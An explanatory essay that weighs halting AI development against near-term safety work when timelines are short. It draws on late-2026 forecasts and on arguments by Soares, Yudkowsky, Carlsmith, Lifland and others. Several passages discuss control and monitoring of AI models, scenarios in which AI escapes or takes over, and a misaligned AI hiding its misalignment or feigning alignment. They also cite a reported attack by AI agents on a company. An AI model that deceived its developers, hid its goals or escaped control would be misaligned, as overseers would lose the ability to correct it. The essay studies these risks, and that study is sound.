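# Whether short AI timelines favor halting development or near-term safety work

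## How too little time can drive a high estimate of catastrophe

Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) put a high probability on catastrophe, by which they mostly mean that people lose control of very capable AI systems and those systems kill or disempower humanity. They usually give this estimate as a single figure, which does not show the reason for it. One person may say 70% because they believe it will take many decades to work out how to make such systems safe. Another may say 70% because they believe researchers would need about five years, but the systems will arrive in two. These two people may favor different responses to the risk.

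Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system's aims and behavior match what its developers or users intend. Developers train these systems on examples and rewards rather than writing out their aims by hand, so a system can end up with aims that nobody chose. Alignment researchers look for ways to prevent that, or at least to detect it. People with short timelines expect AI that can automate AI research, or outperform people at nearly all cognitive work, within a few years. If they are right, researchers have only those few years to find ways to align it before it arrives.

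Automating AI research could bring the deadline forward by speeding up every later advance. Luisa Rodriguez describes how this could happen in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from late 2026. A company hands a large share of its coding and experiments to its own AI. The next, more capable model then arrives sooner and takes over more of the work, so the one after that arrives sooner still. Each round of this loop, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it helps build its successor.

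Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, also reasons in stages. In his view, people at each stage of AI development need enough time to make sure that the next stage's AIs will not destroy humanity, and without that time they fail. He expects a lot from automated alignment research, which is done largely by AI systems, because human researchers are scarce and slow. But he adds that even if AIs do most or all of the work, the amount of time they have still matters.

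### Two people at 70%

A simple model makes the difference between the two kinds of pessimist exact. Let *T* be the number of years until dangerous systems arrive. Let *N* be the number of years of safety research, at today's pace, that it would take to make those systems safe. Nobody knows *N*, so each person spreads some probability over its possible values. Catastrophe follows if the research needs more years than there are:

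P(catastrophe) = P(*N* > *T*)

The model and its numbers are illustrative. Suppose two years remain. Person A thinks the research needs one year with probability 0.3, three years with probability 0.4, five years with probability 0.2 and eight years with probability 0.1. Only the one-year case fits into two years, so A's probability of catastrophe is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. Person B also gives one year a probability of 0.3, but puts the remaining 0.7 on more than 30 years. B's probability of catastrophe is also 0.7.

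Adding four years to the two-year deadline would leave enough time for A's three-year and five-year cases, but not the eight-year case. It would change nothing for B. Doubling the speed of research instead would produce four years' worth of results in two years, enough for A's three-year case but not the five-year one. B's task would shrink from more than 30 years to more than 15, which is still too long.

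| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Two years, today's pace | 70% | 70% |
| Six years, today's pace | 10% | 70% |
| Two years, double the pace | 30% | 70% |

Time-limited risk is the part of a catastrophe estimate that would go away if safety researchers had a few more years before dangerous systems arrive, and difficulty-limited risk is the part that would remain even after those extra years of the same research. With four added years, A's 70% divides into 60 points of time-limited risk and 10 of difficulty-limited risk, while all of B's 70% is difficulty-limited. The split depends on how many years are added. With six, all of A's estimate would be time-limited, and with enough years the same might be true of B's. Most real people's estimates presumably mix the two kinds of risk, so publishing estimates for different amounts of time is more informative than publishing a single figure.

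A's diagnosis is equally a reason to want more time or faster research. Choosing between them depends on things the diagnosis doesn't cover, such as the odds of obtaining four years and the odds of doubling the pace of research.

Faster research gains less time as the deadline approaches, whereas a four-year delay adds four years for as long as somebody can still bring it about. If research runs at *s* times today's pace with *T* years left, the gain is equal to (*s* − 1) × *T* extra years. With two years left, doubling the pace is therefore worth two extra years, and researchers would have to triple it to match a four-year delay. With one year left, doubling is worth only one extra year and leaves A's estimate at 70%, while a four-year delay would still lower it to 10%.

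B may want to stop AI development even more than A does. But B would need the stop to last for decades, or until somebody finds an approach quite unlike today's research. B would gain nothing from a four-year pause followed by a return to business as usual.

Much of the alarm of late 2026 seems to be about having too little time. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, writes that he has seen no plan that could make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027, and he concludes that more time is necessary. His view leaves open whether a good plan could exist for 2035. Zvi also reports that Paul Christiano, a longtime alignment researcher, expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AIs within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, a condition that researchers could in principle meet.

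The model treats safety research as either finished or worthless, although half-finished methods may prevent some disasters. It also assumes that a year of delay is as productive as any other year. That year might be less productive if researchers need more capable systems to make progress, or more productive if they work better without a new generation of models to study every few months. Finally, the model assumes that developers will use a safety method once it exists. These simplifications don't affect the basic point about A and B, but each affects how much a given extension would lower A's risk in practice.

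### Gaining time and using it

Proposals to gain time mainly call for a halt or a slowdown. A halt stops the development of more capable frontier AI (the most advanced systems of the day), whether at one company, in one country or worldwide. A pause is a halt intended to be temporary. A slowdown, which many people now call pacing, lets development continue at a deliberately reduced speed by limiting training, computing power or the use of AI in AI research.

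The effect of stopping also depends on who stops. A developer or country that is ahead of the next can spend the time in its lead on safety without falling behind. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead" and points out that the developer gets only as much time as the lead contains. That may not be much if everybody is racing. A developer can also drop out of the race and devote more of its resources to safety research that others can use, but those who stay in continue to create the risk. Much of the debate therefore concerns collective restraint, in which several companies or countries slow down together or under the supervision of an outside body.

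Near-term safety work treats the expected deadline as fixed. People choose projects they can finish and put to use before then, a selection called triage, after the sorting of patients in an emergency. Two kinds of near-term work that come up often are control and monitoring. Control consists of safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if the AI system is misaligned, for example by restricting what it can access or requiring approval for its riskier actions. Monitoring means checking what AI systems do, and what they write while reasoning, for signs of harmful behavior. Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer or act, and a monitor can read this text, called a chain of thought.

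In the model, automated alignment research would raise the pace, while control replaces the original task with a smaller one. Keeping a possibly misaligned system from doing serious damage for a year or two may take much less research than aligning it. If B's 30 years are the time it takes to align a superhuman system, a safeguard that works without alignment could lower even B's estimate of catastrophe, at least while the safeguard holds. How long it would hold against increasingly capable systems is a separate and harder question.

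A short deadline makes extra time more valuable but leaves less time in which to obtain it. If A already had six years, the risk would be 10%, and four more years would remove only those 10 percentage points. With two years, the same extension removes 60 points. So the shorter the deadline, the stronger A's reason to seek a halt. But a halt needs laws, agreements or means of inspection, and people have to put these in place before the deadline passes. A treaty that takes five years to negotiate would be ready in time if A had six years, but not if A had two and needed it more. Near-term safety work has the same problem, since a two-year research project is of no use to somebody with one year left.

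### Where timelines stood in late 2026

The severity of the time shortage depends on *T*, and several well-known estimates of *T* became much shorter in November 2026. Some forecasters predict when AI will automate coding, others when it will automate AI research, and others when it will beat top experts at nearly everything. These events serve as proxies for the arrival of dangerous systems, though none is quite equivalent to it.

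The best-known evidence on the speed of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and measures their task-completion time horizons. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group uses over a hundred tasks, largely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to complete most of them, recording how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task several times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance is 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work unattended.

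Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives rounded horizons of 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon has recently doubled about every four months.

The measurement has since become less reliable for the most capable models. Lee reports that METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few harder ones to set an upper bound. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.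 The horizons themselves were less stable, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Even when the doubling time is well estimated, extending the trend assumes that the next doubling is comparable to those before it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a reason to check that assumption. It re-estimates the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

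Unlike most work, METR's tasks also have clear success criteria that a computer can check. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but the models are weaker where a task calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next also takes judgment, so this weakness is directly relevant to when AI could take over AI research.

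A different METR study, a review of Anthropic's internal data published on November 5, moved forecasts the most. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its main finding: by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, also with much uncertainty. Anthropic was allowed to redact confidential material, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it found most useful, so readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

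The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, has revised its dates throughout the year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August the group shortened its timelines only slightly, and one of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030.

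Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to the METR review on November 10 with a much larger revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their main milestone is now a "superhuman AI researcher", reached when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. All of the forecasters expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put his median at the end of 2028. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

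Lifland and colleagues support these dates with several methods. Straight extrapolations of recent trends mostly put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match their reading of the METR review, that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The agreement between the methods is less reassuring than it looks, because many of them use the same company's figures and the heavily redacted METR review influenced the forecasters more than any other source. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warn of possible modeling errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion.

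Others agree with the direction of the revision but not its size. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disagrees more fundamentally. He argues that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in actual research, and that the gap is growing. The figures he has in mind include OpenAI's estimate, in *Research acceleration*, that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The agents thus failed more often than not on research tasks of a few hours, while a model from February had already reached even odds at 12 hours on METR's suite. Naam seems right that the benchmarks overstate current research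 ability, but the trend supports him less, since the same success rates were only 23% and 13% in March. A forecaster could accept all of OpenAI's numbers and still expect short timelines, though probably not 2027.

The panel of experts and superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys gives much later dates. Superforecasters have an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events, but their record on AI is not as good. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to give the late dates less weight but not to dismiss them, because a group can misjudge how fast models improve at coding and mathematics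 and still be right that the last and least measurable parts of human work will take a long time to automate.

Person A's estimate of catastrophe depends heavily on which of these forecasters is right. It is 70% with two years left and zero with ten. Person B's estimate is 70% in both cases.

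## The case for halting development to gain time

A halt is the most direct way to get the extra years that Person A lacks. People who call for one disagree about how long it should last and what the time is for, but most of them would accept something like this argument:

1. Making AI that is much more capable than people safe will take years of research.
2. At the current pace of development, those years are not there.
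3. If somebody builds such an AI before researchers know how to make it safe, humanity may die out or lose control of its future, and nobody will be able to undo that.
4. Developers must therefore stop until the research has caught up.

The conclusion also depends on the assumptions that nobody can speed up the research enough to finish it in time and that a halt would do less harm than the risk it removes. Someone could accept the whole argument and still doubt that anybody can bring about a halt.

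Nobody has finished a comparable project, so advocates cannot measure how long the research will take and instead offer reasons to expect delays. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave several in a July 2026 podcast interview, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) wrote up. A capable system that is misaligned may realize this and conceal it until it no longer needs to, so developers can't rely on testing for the fault, fixing it and testing again. They may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and redo training with a different design. Finally, some safety measures take time, such as a safer method that requires a longer training run. Kokotajlo thinks a few months is too little and a year probably is too. He thinks even a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research.

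The second premise depends on the forecasts. If the Forecasting Research Institute's later dates are right, the shortage of time would be smaller or absent. The shortage is worst under plans that rely on racing. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that if American companies race to stay ahead of China, they get only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems.

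### Why more researchers may not replace more years

In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares (2022), who is also at MIRI, explains why hiring more people might not make up for a lack of time. He distinguishes research that many people can do side by side from research that has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the one before.

He illustrates the difference with an invented example. Suppose that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in pieces of five years each, and different people can work on different pieces at once, so 180 people could finish them all in five years. The other 100 person-years form four pieces that take 25 years apiece, however many people join in. If *n* people work on the five-year pieces while others work on the four long ones, the whole project takes

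max(25, 900/*n*) years.

With 36 people on the five-year pieces, both parts take 25 years. Hiring more people does not bring the finishing date forward.

Soares then supposes that dangerous AI is 26 years away, one year more than the long pieces of research need. A discovery that completed all 900 person-years of divisible work but brought the AI forward by two years would be a disaster, because the long pieces take 25 years and would now have only 24. He was arguing against researchers who defend work that makes AI more capable on the grounds that it helps alignment even more. But the same reasoning supports a halt, which adds calendar years and so helps with both kinds of research.

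Soares considers close observation of how models behave the easiest alignment research to divide among researchers, since many people can observe at once. He considers theoretical work the most sequential, especially the search for the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals. In mathematics and physics, he argues, a field often grows up around subtly wrong concepts, and it takes a new generation, trained in the old framework but not attached to it, to find better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, no matter how important the field has become by then.

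In the discussion of Soares's essay, one reader replied that all of his examples come from theory, and that engineering is much easier to divide up, as rapid technological progress in wartime suggests. Another answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle, but that large numbers of engineers could help once somebody does.

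Another objection was that a complete theory may be unnecessary. Researchers might develop practical techniques good enough for the next generation of AI, use that generation to improve the techniques, and so keep just ahead of the danger. This seems to me the stronger of the objections, but the person who made it also thought that in practice this approach would probably require developers to agree not to build anything more powerful than they can align.

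Anyone who relies on the sequential argument should usually favor a long halt over a short one. The figure of 25 years is invented, and Soares calls his real picture more complex. But if the longest unavoidable sequence is close to that long, a four-year pause is nearly useless, and Person A's risk is as hard to reduce as Person B's. A short pause makes most sense if the sequence is only a few years longer than the time remaining.

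The sequential argument is also about research done by humans. If an AI thinks 100 times as fast as a person, a figure Kokotajlo uses, it could get through 25 years of sequential thought in three months. Epoch AI notes in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that automation could speed up research in ways other than adding researchers. For example, AI systems may improve their judgment about what to investigate much faster than people can. Experiments and training runs would not speed up by the same factor, and people would have to trust the AI's conclusions. Still, to show that the missing years must come from a halt, the sequential argument also needs some reason to doubt that AI can do the work safely in the time available.

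### One critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the best-known pessimists about alignment, does not think the problem is impossible. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work. On this view, most of the difficulty is in finding out which ideas work.

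Yudkowsky compares this with a discovery in machine learning. Most neural networks once used sigmoid functions to transform signals between layers, which made networks with many layers hard to train. Researchers took decades to find that a far simpler function, max(*x*, 0), works much better, though anyone can use it once they know about it. He expects that without the textbook, people will try to build superintelligence with the equivalent of sigmoids.

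Scientists normally find out what works by trying things and failing. Yudkowsky argues that this stops working once an AI is capable enough to kill everyone, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. People can experiment on weaker systems first, but their methods then have to work the first time they are used on a dangerous one, which he calls the "first critical try." In his view, either a time limit with unlimited retries or a single try with unlimited time would be a grave challenge by historical standards, and humanity faces both a time limit and a single try.

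A halt gives researchers more time to prepare, but not a second try. They would spend most of that time on systems too weak to be dangerous, and Yudkowsky doubts how much people can learn from those. He expects many problems to appear only in more capable systems. For instance, an AI has to be fairly sophisticated before it can deliberately look aligned to deceive its developers. His argument is therefore a strong reason not to build superintelligence soon, but a weaker reason to expect that a few more years of the same research would make it safe.

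The single-try claim is most convincing if AI passes quickly from harmless to unstoppable. If capabilities grow more gradually, developers may see smaller failures first and learn from them. In the July interview, Rodriguez cited the recent attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face and asked Kokotajlo why developers could not keep learning from such incidents. He answered that they learn only from the failures they can see. An attack that everybody notices is useful evidence, but developers may learn little from it about a system that behaves well because it is waiting.

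Delay can also cause irreversible losses. During a halt, people will die whom a safe superintelligence might have saved, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could strike. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and Carlsmith puts the annual risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. He concludes that even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, a year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by roughly 0.1 to 1 percentage point. The higher figure applies to someone who cares only about people alive today.

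Person A's four-year halt easily passes this test because it lowers the risk by 60 percentage points, an average of 15 a year, while Person B's four-year halt fails because it doesn't lower the risk at all. Carlsmith thinks real delays would probably pass for at least some years, though perhaps not for decades. The irreversibility of an AI catastrophe therefore justifies a long delay only while the delay keeps reducing the risk.

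### Halting to find more capable researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a worldwide halt. They worry about how little time there is, but they also doubt that today's researchers could solve alignment if they had more. In April 2022, Yudkowsky had announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was not going to solve alignment (Kraus, 2025).

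On the book's companion website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why would making humans smarter help?* what they would do with the extra time. They think people are nowhere near solving alignment and are bad at telling when they have a solution. They draw a comparison with alchemists, who sincerely believed they were close to turning lead into gold. Chemistry could recover from generations of such mistakes, but a developer who wrongly believes they have aligned a superintelligence cannot correct the error. More years of research would not help much if researchers were still as wrongly confident at the end.

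Yudkowsky and Soares therefore propose looking for better researchers, and they find enhancing human intelligence the most promising option. They have in mind people a step or two beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Such people would notice their own rationalizations and expect an idea to work only when it really would. Yudkowsky and Soares argue against relying on an AI instead, because an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human scientists would already be dangerous, and people would have no way to check whether its proposal was safe. Enhanced humans would start with ordinary human motives and brains much like anyone else's.

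Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhancing human researchers would not solve the problem of a short deadline. Enhanced researchers would need "a significant number of years or decades" for the work, which would be too long if AI companies finished in six years. The companies would therefore have to shut down first. Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend exploring other options, and they invite people who dislike the idea of enhancement to support the shutdown anyway.

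Carlsmith estimates that the biological route would take more than a decade. Scientists would have to develop a method that works, create enhanced people, and wait for them to do the research at the speed of a biological brain. AI could speed up the first step, but it would do much less for the last. One participant in the discussion of Soares's essay thought highly enhanced adults could exist in 30 years, and said the most promising projects lacked money. If a method worked only on embryos, the first enhanced people could not become researchers for about two decades.

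Carlsmith also considers whole brain emulation, copying the relevant structure of a human brain into a computer accurately enough to preserve the person's abilities and motives. Emulated researchers could think faster than biological ones and run in large numbers. But he thinks the technology is still quite far away, and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. Even with a great deal of help from AI, he expects it would take longer than building capable automated alignment researchers.

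Neither route guarantees that the new researchers would have good intentions. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that enhanced people might try to seize power, and propose to prevent this through gradual enhancement, careful selection and well-designed institutions. They also say it is very uncertain whether the plan would succeed.

The length of the halt is a bigger difficulty. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries might prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years, but he doubts that a halt could last for decades, because research on better algorithms is hard to detect. If he is right about the halt and the biology, the halt would probably end before the enhanced researchers had finished. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that, if the problem is as hard as they believe, a shorter plan would fail too. That is a good reason to try to make a halt last, but it doesn't make a halt of several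 decades more likely.

### Pausing now and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project also wants to gain many years, but it is more hopeful about what AI could contribute during them. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a course called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the premise as the idea that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

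The summary of Kokotajlo's interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, lists four principles behind the plan. The agreement would ban rapid intelligence explosions, or runaway recursive self-improvement. Companies would have to publish how they train and align their models so that outsiders could check the work and build on it. Several companies and countries could reach similar levels of capability, making it harder for any one to dominate. Finally, if the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the computing power built since it began.

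Plan A is a long slowdown in AI development with a halt near the end. AI keeps improving until the mid-2030s, when it can outperform top experts at almost everything, and development then pauses at that level. The pause would give time to produce AI researchers that are really aligned, and then to use them. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo thinks a billion such researchers, working at 100 times human speed, could plausibly solve the rest of the problem in a few years. If they couldn't, the plan would let the pause continue indefinitely.

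Kokotajlo prefers Plan A because he thinks every alternative is worse, but he puts the chance of a total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt it. Plan A gives only a 5% to 20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen.

By December the group wanted a pause straight away. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, sets out its order of preference:

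1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious.
2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. This could be Plan A or Plan S, a stricter shutdown for which MIRI researchers have drafted an agreement.
3. If negotiations fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race whatever happens, resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down. This is Plan B.

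Lifland was responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had argued the day before that stopping or pausing AI is infeasible and undesirable. Amodei's reasons were that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland and Amodei's disagreement depends largely on how many years safety requires. Lifland reads Amodei as thinking that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. That might be true if one or two years of careful work were enough, since the United States could slow down for that long without falling behind China. Lifland thinks safety will take many years, even allowing for the companies' plans to use AI in safety research, and the American lead is much shorter than that. On his estimate, only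 an agreement that includes China can provide enough time.

The obvious objection to the group's first step is that pausing before any agreement would reduce the American lead. Kokotajlo replies that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States also slows China. If so, the lead would shrink by less than the length of the pause, though how much less is uncertain.

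The effect of a pause also depends on what developers stop. In Lifland's modeling, delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Researchers can use the six weeks to improve their algorithms and make up most of the lost time. The group therefore asks for a pause in research and development, not just in training.

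Plan B would make little sense to Yudkowsky and Soares, who think any company that builds superintelligence with current methods will kill everyone. On that view, it does not matter whether an American or a Chinese company gets there first, and nobody gains by resuming. The AI Futures Project thinks a slow and careful American effort would have some chance of going well, so it can prefer a halt and still consider resuming better than losing the race.

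### Comparing a halt with the alternatives

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, both of MIRI, argue for a halt by comparing four courses that governments might take. They describe these in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025):

- **Light-Touch.** Governments mostly leave AI companies alone.
- **US National Project.** The American government races to build advanced AI and then uses its position to control AI development worldwide.
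- **Threat of Sabotage.** Rival countries hold each other back by sabotaging, or threatening to sabotage, projects that get too far ahead.
- **Off Switch and Halt.** Countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and then agree to stop it.

Barnett and Scher prefer Off Switch and Halt because they think every alternative carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. They count loss of control, war, misuse and lasting authoritarian rule among the dangers. A national project, for example, would have to stay ahead of its rivals without provoking a war, protect its models from theft, and solve alignment before it lost its lead. Its leaders would then have to refrain from abusing enormous power. A halt would not require anyone to solve alignment by a particular date.

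A halt requires rivals to agree and to keep to the agreement, which may be harder than meeting several of the other conditions combined, so a plan that depends on fewer conditions is not necessarily more likely to succeed. The comparison is stronger evidence that a halt would be the best of the four outcomes than that governments are likely to achieve it.

Someone who is unsure whether AI development needs to stop can still support building the off switch, so that governments are able to stop it. Carlsmith is less convinced than Barnett and Scher that a halt should be the main goal, but he strongly supports developing this ability, which he calls "building the brakes".

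### Does a halt only postpone the problem?

Critics sometimes object that a halt does nothing to solve the alignment problem. Yudkowsky himself made a version of this objection in *AGI Ruin*. As computing power gets cheaper and algorithms improve, he argued, weaker and weaker actors become able to build dangerous AI. If all the powerful actors hold back together, they only delay the deadline, unless hardware and software progress stops completely worldwide.

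For Person A, however, a delay is what is missing. Each of these proposals includes useful work during the halt, without which the objection would be decisive. Yudkowsky and Soares would change who does the research, while the AI Futures Project would train AI researchers that people can trust.

A more serious version of the objection is that a halt could make the danger worse when it ends. Forethought points out in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that Plan A holds back software from about 2030 but lets total computing power grow, which would be about 100 times greater by 2033 and another 100 times greater by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, companies could run an intelligence explosion on 10,000 times as much computing power as when the deal began, which would make the explosion much faster. The AI Futures Project anticipated this, so it wants the parties to destroy new computing power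 if the deal fails. Much depends on whether they could do so during a breakdown, when each would have a strong reason to keep its own.

In the two-year model, the risk without a halt is 70%. Suppose instead that a halt starts now, lasts four years and then collapses. If the race resumed where it had stopped, Person A would have six years of research in total and the risk would be 10%. If extra computing power cut the final two years to three months, A would have four and a quarter years. That is enough for the three-year case but not the five-year one, so the risk would be 30%.

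A halt generally gains time if it lasts longer than the time lost when it collapses. But calendar time may understate the loss. AI systems would be most capable of helping with alignment research just before superintelligence, so losing 21 months then could set alignment back more than losing 21 months today.

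## The case for near-term safety work under a deadline

People who prioritize near-term safety work may well agree that a halt would be better, but they want to prepare for the chance that none will happen. If companies and governments keep racing, somebody will train very capable AI systems on roughly the current schedule. The only safety methods that can help at that point are ones that already work and that the developer is willing to use. Improving those methods lowers the risk even if it doesn't solve the problem permanently.

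Advocates of a halt share much of this doubt. The AI Futures Project thinks there is at least an 80% chance that nothing like Plan A happens. If Person A gets no extra time, doubling the pace of research lowers A's risk by 40 percentage points. If the chance of getting no extra time is 80%, doubling the pace lowers A's overall risk by at least 32 points. Actual near-term work may achieve far less, but researchers can start it without first persuading a government.

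A doubling does nothing for Person B, which is one reason these plans rely so much on control and monitoring.

### Choosing work that can be ready in time

Triage means favoring projects that researchers can finish before the deadline, that apply to the kinds of models companies already build, and that would still help if the developer were in a hurry. Even an excellent method can fail any of these tests. For example, a proof technique that works only for a new kind of AI is of little use if companies keep building the current kind.

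In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) similarly consider timing when choosing safety methods. They write that some approaches might offer strong theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time, while others are rougher and more experimental but available sooner. They are highly uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive, but they find 2030 plausible. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, with safeguards that a developer could put in place quickly whenever necessary, and they concentrate on methods that fit easily into the way companies train models now.

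They also assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly without a large increase in computing power or research effort. This lets them test methods on today's models and prepare for the next few steps up in scale, rather than for arbitrarily capable AI. They leave new risks from superintelligence for future work. If progress is less gradual than they expect, their methods could be wrong for the systems that arrive, even if they are ready on time.

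Shah and colleagues think slower research also deserves investment, including formal methods and agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act). *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a safer design called Scientist AI, recommends running short-term and long-term projects in parallel so that the best result so far is ready to use at any time. The short-term project is a guardrail that estimates how harmful granting a user's request could be. The long-term project aims for much stronger guarantees, but there may only be time to finish the guardrail.

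Strict triage would drop the long-term project, along with most of the theoretical work that Soares considers the most sequential, which nobody can finish in two years. If alignment depends on such work, triage would favor quick research over research that could succeed. Defenders of triage can answer that a theory half finished at the deadline protects nobody. I find this persuasive for somebody who is confident of the deadline, but much less so for somebody who thinks it could be ten years away.

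Haste also affects whether a developer will use a finished method. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that works on control, considers an extreme case and asks what could be done at a company that hardly takes misalignment seriously but employs ten people who do. He contrasts this company with a careful developer that wants a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use. The careful developer might aim for less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in their first year of deployment, but Shlegeris thinks competition makes this much caution unlikely.

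Those ten people could use only measures that take few resources, with perhaps 3% of the company's computing power. The measures also could not make other people's jobs harder, because the company would drop any that did. Complicated methods are acceptable if one team can handle all the complexity. Shlegeris adds that many more concerned researchers will work outside the company than inside it, so outsiders should produce safety research that the ten can use.

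In the discussion, Rohin Shah, the Google DeepMind paper's lead author, replied that almost anything useful disrupts other people's work. He also thought ten people out of a thousand would get something like 0.3% of the computing power. But he conceded that they could probably monitor the company's internal use of AI after the fact, and that even 0.3% would be enough for useful safety work. So the disagreement is mainly over how many methods a hurried developer would tolerate, and both views include monitoring among them.

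Triage should include some slow work, which has to begin early because AI will not speed it up much later. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, gives the examples of physical security and a company's safety culture, which can take months or years to improve. But researchers may do better to postpone a large programming project that AI could soon finish in days. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* suggests that forecasts of which research AI will automate first should influence what people work on now.

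### Hobbhahn's plan for 2027

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, published a few months earlier in January 2025, Hobbhahn (2025) applied this way of thinking to a whole company. He wrote that an AI able to replace a top researcher at a leading AI company could plausibly exist by 2027, which was also his median forecast. He imagined a company that believed this and was ready to carry out his plan, but would accept no more than three months of delay. He sketched the minimum that such a company should do and asked others to write a better plan.

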